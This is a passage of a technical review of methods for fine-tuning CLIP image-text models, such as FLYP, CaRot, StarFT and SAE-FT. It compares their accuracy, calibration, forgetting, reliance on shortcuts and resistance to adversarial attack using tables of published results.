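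Self-distillation also ties the model only loosely to the pretrained one. The moving average starts at the pretrained weights and updates every 500 steps, keeping at most 90% of its old value each time. After 25,000 steps, or 50 updates, the pretrained weights make up no more than 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of the average. By then the model is matching a version of itself from several thousand steps earlier. This slows the model's drift but sets no fixed limit on how far it can go.

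The benefit of self-distillation seems to come from the earlier model's predictions, not merely from softer targets. Oh and colleagues tried label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the target probability from the right match to the wrong ones. Adding it to the contrastive loss and CaRot's right-angle term raised OOD accuracy only from 59.51% to 59.60%, whereas adding self-distillation instead raised it to 62.55%.

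### CaRot's error bound

Oh and colleagues derived CaRot from an upper bound on OOD error. It concerns a two-class problem in which a classifier h gives a probability between 0 and 1. Its error ε is the mean squared difference between that probability and the output of a well-calibrated predictor, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h)\;\le\;\hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h)+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}+\Delta+\text{(a term that shrinks with more training data)}$$

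Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the combined ID and OOD error of the best single classifier for both distributions. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix on ID data, after rescaling each feature to unit variance. A small value means that some combination of features barely varies in the ID data, so those data provide little information about how the classifier will behave when that combination does vary.

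CaRot is designed to reduce the first two terms on the right-hand side, using self-distillation to improve ID calibration and the right-angle term to raise $\sigma_{\min}$. A second version of the bound has the same right-hand side but limits the sum of OOD classification error and a measure of how decisive the predictions are, not classification error alone.

The proof needs several strong assumptions:

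- The classifier's output is a sum of functions, each depending on one feature.
- Each feature has the same distribution in the ID and OOD data, although the features may combine differently.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution.
- Calibration error is always larger OOD than ID.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not satisfy the normality assumption, but defend it by citing results showing that infinitely wide networks do. The assumption about individual features also seems doubtful for a shift from photographs to sketches.

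Even where the assumptions hold, the bound gives almost no information about the size of the error. Rescaled features have an average singular value of one, so the smallest cannot exceed one. ViT-B/16's image vectors have 512 entries, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least 512, while the error on the left side of the inequality cannot exceed 1. The inequality would therefore hold for any classifier. Oh and colleagues concede that the bound seems loose and rely on experiments for support. They trained 111 small networks on synthetic data and found that ID calibration error and $1/\sigma_{\min}$ together correlated strongly with OOD error.

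The bound does not explain FLYP either. It includes neither the pretraining loss nor the fine-tuning loss, so FLYP could benefit only by changing one of its terms. FLYP has a lower ID calibration error than standard fine-tuning (0.064 vs. 0.088). But the error is even lower for LP-FT (0.051), which uses cross-entropy, so good calibration doesn't require the contrastive loss.

There is no published evidence that FLYP raises $\sigma_{\min}$ relative to cross-entropy. Oh and colleagues compare singular values only for the contrastive loss with and without the right-angle term. That term enlarged the small singular values but added only 0.1 points to FLYP's OOD accuracy. With cross-entropy, it raised OOD accuracy by 1.6 points on its own but lowered it by 0.6 when combined with self-distillation. Self-distillation is the more important part of CaRot.

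### Cross-entropy with a penalty on drift

The strongest evidence against the matching hypothesis comes from Morelli and colleagues' work on SAE-FT, published in May 2026. As a baseline for that method, they fine-tuned the image encoder and a linear head with cross-entropy, and added a squared penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert r_{\text{ft}} - r_0\rVert^2$$

Here $r_{\text{ft}}$ is an image's vector in the model being trained, and $r_0$ is the same image's vector in the pretrained model. The penalty needs only a frozen copy of the image encoder. It made each training step about 2% slower and used about 9% more memory.

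SAE-FT replaces this penalty with one based on a sparse autoencoder trained on the pretrained model's vectors. The autoencoder represents each vector with 16 of its 2,048 features. One part of the penalty discourages changes that these features cannot represent, and the other discourages activating features that were inactive before fine-tuning. The model can still strengthen or weaken the already active features.

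For ViT-B/16, the scores on ImageNet and four shifted sets were as follows, in percent. The scores for the first three methods are copied from other papers:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Standard fine-tuning | FLYP | Cross-entropy and squared penalty | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
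| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 44.5 | 48.5 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| Mean of the four shifted sets | 59.5 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 64.6 |

The squared penalty beats FLYP by 3.9 points on the shifted sets with no loss of ImageNet accuracy. Its biggest lead is 7.2 points on ImageNet-R, where FLYP loses the most accuracy relative to the zero-shot model. With the penalty, the fine-tuned model is more accurate than the zero-shot model on all four sets. This method does not use the contrastive loss or train the text encoder.

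The form of the penalty hardly matters. A penalty on absolute instead of squared differences averaged 64.3%, and one that restricted changes to a few main directions of the pretrained vectors averaged 64.5%. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's advantage over these simpler penalties marginal and present the method mainly as a way to make the changes easier to interpret.

### How the penalty was tuned

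Morelli and colleagues do not give the strength of the squared penalty or explain how they chose it. For SAE-FT, they say they found the strengths by a search but do not name the data they used. If they chose the strengths using the shifted test sets, the scores would be somewhat too high.

The overall penalty strength probably matters little for SAE-FT. Raising λ from 50 to 90 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised the shifted average from 64.3% to 64.7%. The main result uses λ = 70, which is not the best value for either measure. Every strength in this range beats FLYP by at least 3.7 points on the shifted average. If the squared penalty is similarly insensitive to its strength, tuning cannot explain its lead.

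The design of the autoencoder matters much more. Four alternative designs averaged between 60.7% and 62.4% on the shifted sets, and the default was the best on all five test sets. This may be partly because Morelli and colleagues tuned the penalty strengths only for the default. The squared penalty has no autoencoder, so it avoids this problem.

A bigger concern is that the comparison with FLYP is uncontrolled. Morelli and colleagues trained with batches of 32 for ten epochs, or about 400,000 updates, compared with 25,000 for FLYP. Their ViT-B/16 table has no unpenalised run with these settings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. They do report such a comparison for SigLIP 2, another image-text model. Fine-tuning it without a penalty averaged 60.5% on the shifted sets and SAE-FT averaged 73.0%, so limiting drift added 12.5 points.

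The benefit also depends on the pretrained model being good at the task. The squared penalty did not help on iWildCam's new cameras, where zero-shot CLIP does badly.

### Keeping FLYP's loss and adding a limit

StarFT, by Kim and colleagues, keeps FLYP's contrastive loss and adds a second term that limits drift. The stated aim is to stop the model from learning to rely on irrelevant features such as the background. It works like this:

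1. Ask a language model for features that could mislead an image classifier, then for phrases that describe them, such as "in the snow" or "on the beach".
2. During training, add one of these phrases to each image's class prompt.
3. For each image, compute how the pretrained model and the model in training divide probability among the altered prompts of the other classes.
4. Penalise the difference between these two distributions, with a weight that falls steadily during training.

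The second term leaves out prompts for the image's own class, so the model can still learn the right label. With ViT-B/16, StarFT scores 82.9% on ImageNet and 64.4% on the four shifted sets, 0.3 and 3.8 points above FLYP. With ViT-L/14, it scores 86.4% and 76.1%, 0.2 and 3.3 points above FLYP.

An ablation shows how much of this comes from the misleading phrases:

| Training | ImageNet (%) | Mean of four shifted sets (%) |
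|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| Match the pretrained model on plain prompts | 80.4 | 63.2 |
| Match it on prompts with random words added | 82.3 | 63.8 |
| Match it on prompts with misleading phrases | 82.7 | 64.2 |
| Full StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 |

Matching the pretrained model on plain prompts provides 2.6 points of the 3.8-point OOD gain, but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.2. Random words recover most of that drop and bring the OOD gain to 3.2 points. The chosen phrases add only 0.4 points more on each measure. StarFT therefore seems to work mostly by keeping the model's outputs close to the pretrained ones, and only slightly by targeting backgrounds. The effect of matching on plain prompts is less certain than the other two effects, because the FLYP scores appear to come from a different team's run.

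Results with weight interpolation, which also pulls a model back towards its pretrained state, support this reading. Kim and colleagues found that interpolation raised FLYP's average under distribution shift by 2.0 points but StarFT's by only 0.1, and they suggest that StarFT already does something similar during training.

### The two losses with and without a limit

The next table compares these methods on ViT-B/16. It also includes Lipsum-FT, which trains with cross-entropy and uses random texts to help preserve the pretrained model. The Lipsum-FT scores come from Oh and colleagues' table, but they look copied from an earlier paper, since all five are rounded to one decimal place.

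| Loss | Limit on drift | ImageNet (%) | Mean of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy | random texts (Lipsum-FT) | 83.3 | 62.7 |
| Cross-entropy | squared penalty on image vectors | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| Contrastive | none (FLYP) | 82.7 | 60.6 |
| Contrastive | self-distillation and right-angle term (CaRot) | 83.1 | 64.0 |
| Contrastive | outputs on altered prompts (StarFT) | 82.9 | 64.4 |

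Without a limit, the contrastive loss leads by 1.9 points on the shifted sets. With the best limit for each loss, the two are level. The pattern is the same on the larger ViT-L/14, where SAE-FT scores 76.0% and StarFT scores 76.1%. This fits the drift hypothesis better than the matching hypothesis, though the results come from different teams and use different limits. In CaRot's ablation, which applies the same limit to both losses, the contrastive loss still leads by about 1.6 points.

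A direct test would add Morelli and colleagues' squared penalty to FLYP, vary the penalty's strength for both losses, and compare the losses at equal drift. This would require measuring FLYP's drift, which Morelli and colleagues did not do.

### A contrastive loss that departs from pretraining

Oh, Kang and Ryu (September 2026) also challenge the matching hypothesis, but for a different reason. In *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, they argue that copying the pretraining loss makes learning harder because it treats images of the same class as unrelated. Their method keeps a contrastive loss but changes much else.

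For each image in a batch, they make a second version with two random alterations, such as a colour change or a rotation, and name those alterations in the second version's prompt. The loss compares all the original and altered images with all the original and altered prompts, and counts every same-class pair as a correct match. At a later stage, they blend the vectors of different images and blend their prompts' vectors in the same proportions.

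The loss has an extra term for each image. If p is the total probability that the model gives to all the correct matches, this term is

$$-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This term is meant to keep the training signal strong when an image has many correct matches, but unlike cross-entropy, it does not fade as the model improves. Its gradients on the correct scores always add up to −1, while those of cross-entropy add up to p − 1, where p is the total probability the model gives the correct matches. When p is 0.99, that is only −0.01. The term therefore keeps raising the correct scores for images the model already classifies confidently, and only CLIP's cap on its scores stops the loss from falling without limit.

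On its own, this should increase drift. Yet Oh, Kang and Ryu report that their method keeps improving with longer training, while several earlier methods get worse. One possible reason is the low learning rate. On ImageNet, they trained the encoders at 0.00000125, an eighth of the rate in FLYP's released command, for 25 epochs instead of ten. Their learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs is about a third of FLYP's, so the encoders may have moved less.

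With ViT-B/16, the method reaches 83.3% on ImageNet, 0.7 points above FLYP's published score. To isolate the loss, they compared several versions on the smaller ViT-B/32, all with the altered images and prompts:

| Loss | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's pretraining loss | 73.7 | 46.4 |
| Same-class pairs count as correct | 78.4 | 51.0 |
| With the extra term | 79.0 | 51.1 |
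| With the extra term and blending | 79.4 | 51.4 |

CLIP's loss does far worse here than the version that allows several correct matches. This is weaker evidence against exact matching than it looks, because the set-up puts CLIP's loss at a disadvantage. Every image has both an original and an altered prompt in the batch, and CLIP's loss counts only one of them as correct, so every image has at least one collision, with a prompt almost identical to its own. In an ordinary FLYP batch on ImageNet, only about 40% of images have a collision.

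The extra term, which the paper is named after, adds 0.6 points on ImageNet but only 0.1 on the shifted sets. Most of the improvement in this table comes from allowing several correct matches.

The PatchCamelyon result doesn't fit their argument well. The dataset has only two classes, so treating images of the same class as unrelated should do the most harm there, yet their method scores 89.4%, below FLYP's 90.3%. Their method beats FLYP on the other five datasets in the comparison by 0.3 to 1.8 points, though nearly all the FLYP scores match those in Goyal and colleagues' paper and were probably copied from it. Their method also takes up to 1.7 times as long per training step as FLYP and uses up to 1.6 times as much memory.

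This work shows that a contrastive loss can differ from the pretraining loss and still do well. It is weaker evidence on whether the same change would improve FLYP, because the change was not tested in FLYP's set-up.

### Does class frequency explain part of the gain?

FLYP might also benefit because its loss gives classes different weights depending on how often they appear in a batch. This would be a side effect of the formula, unrelated to pretraining or drift. None of the studies cited here tests this possibility.

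The mathematics does give a clear prediction. For each image, the loss asks which of the prompts in the batch came with it. The other prompts are there by chance, so common classes supply more of them. Write P(c | x) for the true probability that image x belongs to class c, and $\pi_c$ for that class's share of the training data. With one prompt per class, the ideal score is

$$s_c(x) = \log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\pi_c} + \text{constant}$$

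The text-to-image half of the loss has the same ideal scores, so a perfectly trained FLYP model would classify images as if all classes were equally common. Cross-entropy's ideal score is log P(c | x), without the division by $\pi_c$.

Suppose 35% of the camera-trap photographs are empty and 0.1% show a certain antelope. For a blurry photograph with a 90% chance of being empty and a 5% chance of showing the antelope, a model trained with cross-entropy would predict "empty". A model trained with FLYP would divide each probability by the class's frequency, which gives about 2.6 for "empty" (0.90/0.35) and 50 for "antelope" (0.05/0.001), and would predict "antelope". It would find more rare animals but also raise more false alarms. Macro F1 depends on both, so this weighting could raise or lower the score on iWildCam.

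One could test this without retraining by adding log $\pi_c$ to a FLYP model's score for each class $c$ on iWildCam, and subtracting it from a standard fine-tuned model's scores. If class frequency explains FLYP's gain on familiar cameras, the first change should remove most of the gain and the second should reproduce it.

Class frequency cannot be the whole explanation for FLYP's gains, since FLYP also beats standard fine-tuning in few-shot tests with exactly equal classes.

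### Pretraining data and pretraining loss

The matching hypothesis is more plausible if CLIP's robustness came from the contrastive loss. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of that robustness: the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of language in training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They found that diversity was the main cause and that the others, including the contrastive loss, contributed little or nothing.

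They measured effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. The expected accuracy comes from a trend fitted to models trained only on ImageNet. The adjustment is needed because more accurate models usually do better on shifted data even if they are no more robust. On ImageNetV2, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP models lose about 6.

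To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. This text contained the class name in 94% of cases. They then trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP from scratch on the images and captions with the contrastive loss, and trained the same image encoder on the same images with class labels.

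The contrastive models followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet models, so the contrastive loss and the captions did not reproduce CLIP's robustness. But the best of these models reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R, so the test covers much lower accuracies than FLYP's.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the data diverse but removed most of the language. They first trained an image encoder on 15 million captioned web images, using only the images. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier, with labels they got from a simple search of the captions for class names. This method used no language model, but it matched the accuracy of CLIP training on the same data. They conclude that captions help robustness only indirectly, by making it easier to train on varied, unlabelled images.

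These experiments trained models from scratch, so the contrastive loss may still help preserve robustness that a model already has. But they weaken the case for matching the pretraining loss exactly, because FLYP keeps the contrastive loss, which contributed little to robustness, and replaces the diverse data, which contributed most. Mixing some captioned web images into FLYP's batches would make its fine-tuning data more like the pretraining data.

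## What does the method fail to preserve or prevent?

Fine-tuning with FLYP makes CLIP worse at recognising many classes outside the task, and overconfident on unfamiliar images. It also does not stop CLIP from relying on backgrounds or protect it against images that an attacker has altered. Standard fine-tuning has similar weaknesses, although it often preserves more of CLIP's original abilities.

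### Classes outside the task

A FLYP model keeps its text encoder, so it can still try to recognize any class named in a prompt. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it this way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech101 and STL-10, four datasets of mostly everyday objects and animals. FLYP's average accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 86.7% for the pretrained model and 83.1% for standard fine-tuning. More than half of FLYP's drop in the average came from CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 64.2%.

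This is an easy test of forgetting because the classes overlap heavily with ImageNet's. Mukhoti and colleagues left CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 out of their tests of ImageNet models for that reason.

Chopra and colleagues used a wider range of datasets. These are their zero-shot accuracies for ViT-B/32 before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Pretrained (%) | Standard fine-tuning (%) | FLYP (%) |
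|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 95.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 84.0 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 80.5 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 41.4 | 40.3 | 38.6 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 15.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 45.3 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| Flowers102 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 50.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 51.5 | 45.4 | 33.7 |
| Mean | 59.3 | 57.2 | 54.4 |

FLYP improves slightly on objects and pets but loses 10 points on flowers and nearly 18 on cars. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds but hardly any flowers, and its car classes are broad types such as "sports car" rather than makes and models.

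The two studies disagree about whether FLYP forgets more than standard fine-tuning. Cars account for about half of FLYP's 2.8-point deficit in the second study, and the first study tested nothing similar. Chopra and colleagues also used the same training schedule for every method, which may have suited FLYP poorly, as it seems to have on ImageNet itself.

Changes to the text encoder could explain much of the drop on cars. FLYP trains it only to tell ImageNet's 1,000 class names apart, so nothing prevents the vectors for two models of Audi from moving closer together. Standard fine-tuning doesn't change the text encoder, so a zero-shot test can still use the original one.

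FLYP's loss does not limit how far the model's weights move, and its average zero-shot accuracy is lower than that of standard fine-tuning. Yet Chopra and colleagues list FLYP among the methods that keep weights close to their pretrained values, which they argue preserves zero-shot accuracy, and they list standard fine-tuning as having no such limit. Either FLYP's weights move further than they assume, or staying close is not enough to preserve zero-shot accuracy.

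### What the image encoder forgets

Some of the lost accuracy is recoverable. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the image encoder's outputs. These classifiers show whether the image vectors still contain the information needed for classification, even if the prompts no longer match them.

Fine-tuning can lower zero-shot accuracy much more than it lowers the accuracy of a new linear classifier. After FLYP fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, zero-shot accuracy on Stanford Cars fell by 58.0 points and linear-classifier accuracy fell by 14.6. With standard fine-tuning, the drops were 46.1 and 5.7 points.

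Even by the gentler measure, FLYP caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning on seven of the ten tasks. FLYP's average accuracy on the other datasets hardly changed after fine-tuning on cars, fell by 1.6 points after ImageNet, and fell by between 8.5 and 10.7 points after traffic signs, handwritten digits or house numbers.

Fine-tuning on several tasks in a row gave a similar result. In three sequences of three tasks each, FLYP lost 5.2 to 6.7 points on datasets outside the sequence, while standard fine-tuning lost about 5.

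Larger models forgot less. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with FLYP, average performance on five datasets unlike ImageNet fell by 4.2 points for ResNet-50 and 2.4 points for ViT-L/14. Standard fine-tuning caused almost the same drops, 4.0 and 2.3 points.

Weight interpolation removes much of the forgetting, and most of the difference between the two methods. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient on the fine-tuning task's own validation data and measured the average loss on five other datasets:

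| Fine-tuning task | FLYP (points lost) | FLYP, interpolated | Standard (points lost) | Standard, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | 6.5 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.8 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 7.2 |

LDIFS, another fine-tuning method, prevents most forgetting during training. It uses cross-entropy and penalises changes to the image encoder's internal outputs at five points in the network. When training started from a linear probe, average accuracy on other tasks rose in eight of ten cases, and ImageNet accuracy was within 0.1 points of FLYP's. In a test on EuroSAT, penalising changes only at the last layer worked much less well.

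### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One sorts the N test images into M bins by the model's confidence in its chosen class, then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of images in bin m. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 images and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident on another 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

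Oh and colleagues measured this for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and the five shifted sets:

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets | Shifted mean, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.057 | 0.074 | |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.121 |
| LP-FT | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| FLYP | 0.064 | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| CaRot | 0.047 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

On the shifted sets, FLYP's calibration error is two and a half times as large as the zero-shot model's. On ImageNet, FLYP is almost as well calibrated as the zero-shot model, so someone who checked only ordinary validation data would see little wrong.

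On the sketches, FLYP is slightly more accurate than the zero-shot model (49.8% against 48.3%), but its calibration error is more than twice as large (0.220 against 0.085). If FLYP is overconfident in every confidence bin, as fine-tuned networks usually are, its average confidence is about 72%.

LP-FT's advantage over FLYP in this table doesn't extend to the other two model sizes. With ResNet-50, LP-FT's error on the shifted sets is 0.327 and FLYP's is 0.213. With ViT-L/14, FLYP's error is 0.147, while the two cross-entropy methods have errors of 0.204 and 0.252.

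Interpolation helps standard fine-tuning most and leaves it better calibrated than FLYP on the shifted sets, though about 1 point less accurate.

Another common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen on familiar data, which changes the model's confidence but not its predictions. It reduced calibration error on shifted data to 0.126 for standard fine-tuning and 0.098 for LP-FT, both higher than the unscaled zero-shot model's error. The published figure for FLYP is 0.122, but all seven of FLYP's figures in the table of scaled results are identical to the zero-shot model's, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

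Changing the training loss works better. Adding only CaRot's self-distillation term to FLYP cut its calibration error under distribution shift from 0.184 to 0.077, almost the zero-shot level. With cross-entropy, the same term cut the error only from 0.219 to 0.170. The contrastive loss is evidently compatible with good calibration but doesn't produce it on its own.

### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

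A shortcut is a feature that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't define it, such as water behind a duck. The Waterbirds dataset tests for this shortcut by placing landbirds and waterbirds on both land and water backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background shows how badly a model does when the background is misleading.

Kim and colleagues tested their ImageNet models on Waterbirds and two other datasets with prompts alone, without training on any of them. PACS groups its images by style (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and CIFAR-10.02 combines two collections of the same ten classes. The accuracies, in percent, were:

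| Test | Zero-shot | Standard fine-tuning | FLYP | StarFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 25.9 | 27.1 | 21.5 | 40.2 |
| Waterbirds, average | 87.1 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| PACS, worst group | 87.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| PACS, average | 93.0 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02, worst group | 47.0 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10.02, average | 87.0 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 90.2 |

On Waterbirds, FLYP's average accuracy is 0.1 points higher than the zero-shot model's, but its worst-group accuracy is 4.4 points lower. The average doesn't show this drop because it gives more weight to larger groups. If all four groups had equal weight, FLYP's average could not exceed 80.4%, even if it made no mistakes outside the worst group.

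The zero-shot model already does very badly in its worst group, so FLYP mostly inherits the problem, though it seems to make it slightly worse. FLYP's accuracy fell in both groups where the background conflicts with the bird, which suggests that it relies more on backgrounds. However, Kim and colleagues give no margins of error, so the difference between FLYP and standard fine-tuning may not be reliable. Their heat maps also show FLYP attending mostly to the snow around a husky and the sand around a rattlesnake, but these are only two selected classes.

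FLYP's 14-point gain in the worst group of CIFAR-10.02 is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the groups are different sources of images and standard fine-tuning gained even more. StarFT, which uses prompts about backgrounds during training, does best on Waterbirds but still misclassifies most images in its worst group.

Test scores on shifted data can reveal which feature a model relies on only if the shift separates that feature from the alternatives. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still played competently but had learned the wrong goal, which no test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed. Image classifiers don't pursue goals, but their test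 scores have the same limitation. ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet's collection process, so huskies probably appear in snow about as often in both, and a model that relies on snow could do well on either. Good accuracy on sketches shows that a model doesn't depend entirely on colour or photographic texture, but it could still use other shortcuts. Waterbirds tests reliance on backgrounds directly, though only for two kinds of bird. A high score can therefore rule out dependence on particular shortcuts without showing that the model relies on the intended feature everywhere.

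### Adversarially altered images

FLYP does not protect a model against adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels very slightly in whatever way most increases the model's error. When Chopra and colleagues let an attack change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range, FLYP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 0%. Standard fine-tuning also scored 0%, as did the pretrained model, so FLYP did not remove any existing resistance.

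The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on altered images. An established version for CLIP, TeCoA, does this with cross-entropy on labelled ImageNet images. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models*, tested whether CLIP's contrastive loss would work better. Their method, AdvFLYP, solves

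$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(\{(I_i+\delta_i,\,T_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)$$

where θ is the image encoder's weights, $\delta_i$ is the change to image i, ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value, and L is the contrastive loss. At each step, the attack alters a whole batch of images to raise the loss, and training then updates the image encoder to lower it. The text encoder stays frozen.

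AdvFLYP uses a million image-caption pairs from LAION, not labelled images. Xing and colleagues also tried FLYP's own recipe of labelled ImageNet images and class prompts. They tested every model on 14 other datasets, with changes of up to 1/255 and a strong set of attacks called AutoAttack:

| Training loss | Data | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy on normal images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | none | 0.05 | 62.0 |
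| Cross-entropy (TeCoA) | labelled ImageNet | 32.2 | 51.4 |
| Contrastive | labelled ImageNet | 31.2 | 51.7 |
| Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | web images and captions | 34.9 | 54.3 |
| Cross-entropy, penalty on output changes | labelled ImageNet | 33.9 | 54.3 |
| Contrastive, penalty on output changes | web images and captions | 37.4 | 53.9 |

Matching the pretraining loss without matching the pretraining data did not improve resistance to attack. With the same contrastive loss, replacing labelled images with image-text pairs from the web raised accuracy by 3.7 points under attack and 2.6 points on normal images.

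The web pairs have more varied images than labelled ImageNet, and nearly every image has its own caption, which largely avoids class collisions. In a batch of 256 labelled ImageNet images, more than a fifth share their class with another image. To separate the two effects, Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model write captions for ImageNet's images. Contrastive training on these captions beat the earlier methods, but by less than training on web pairs did. Better texts therefore seem to explain part of the gain, and more varied images the rest.

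Limiting drift also helps. One penalty keeps the model's outputs on altered images close to those of the original CLIP and to its own outputs on the unaltered images. Adding it to cross-entropy fine-tuning on labelled ImageNet brings performance under attack within about 1 point of plain AdvFLYP. When both methods use the penalty, AdvFLYP leads by 3.5 points, so the choice of data still matters.

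Someone who cares about one particular task still needs its labels, and these results do not mean that web captions would work better than labels in ordinary fine-tuning. The 14 test datasets exclude ImageNet. On ImageNet, under a different attack, the penalised cross-entropy method scores 39.4% and AdvFLYP with all its penalties scores 31.2%. On normal ImageNet images, they score 61.7% and 52.4% respectively.

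Copying pretraining more closely did not always help. CLIP's pretraining and FLYP both train the text encoder, but when Xing and colleagues also trained it, accuracy under attack fell from 37.7% to 33.9% and accuracy on normal images fell from 55.8% to 53.8%. In Goyal and colleagues' controls, however, freezing the text encoder made FLYP worse. The results may differ because Goyal and colleagues tested FLYP on the task it had trained for, while Xing and colleagues tested on other tasks, where changing the text encoder can do harm.

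Adversarial training need not reduce ordinary accuracy as much as these figures suggest. Chopra and colleagues' method, GRACE, uses cross-entropy to train only small additions to CLIP's frozen weights, and alters both the images and the weights during training. It scored 25.4% on attacked ImageNet images and 74.2% on normal ones, the latter 2 points above their FLYP run. Its zero-shot average on their eight other datasets was 59.6%, slightly above the pretrained model's, but fell to 21.1% under attack, barely better than TeCoA's 20.8%.
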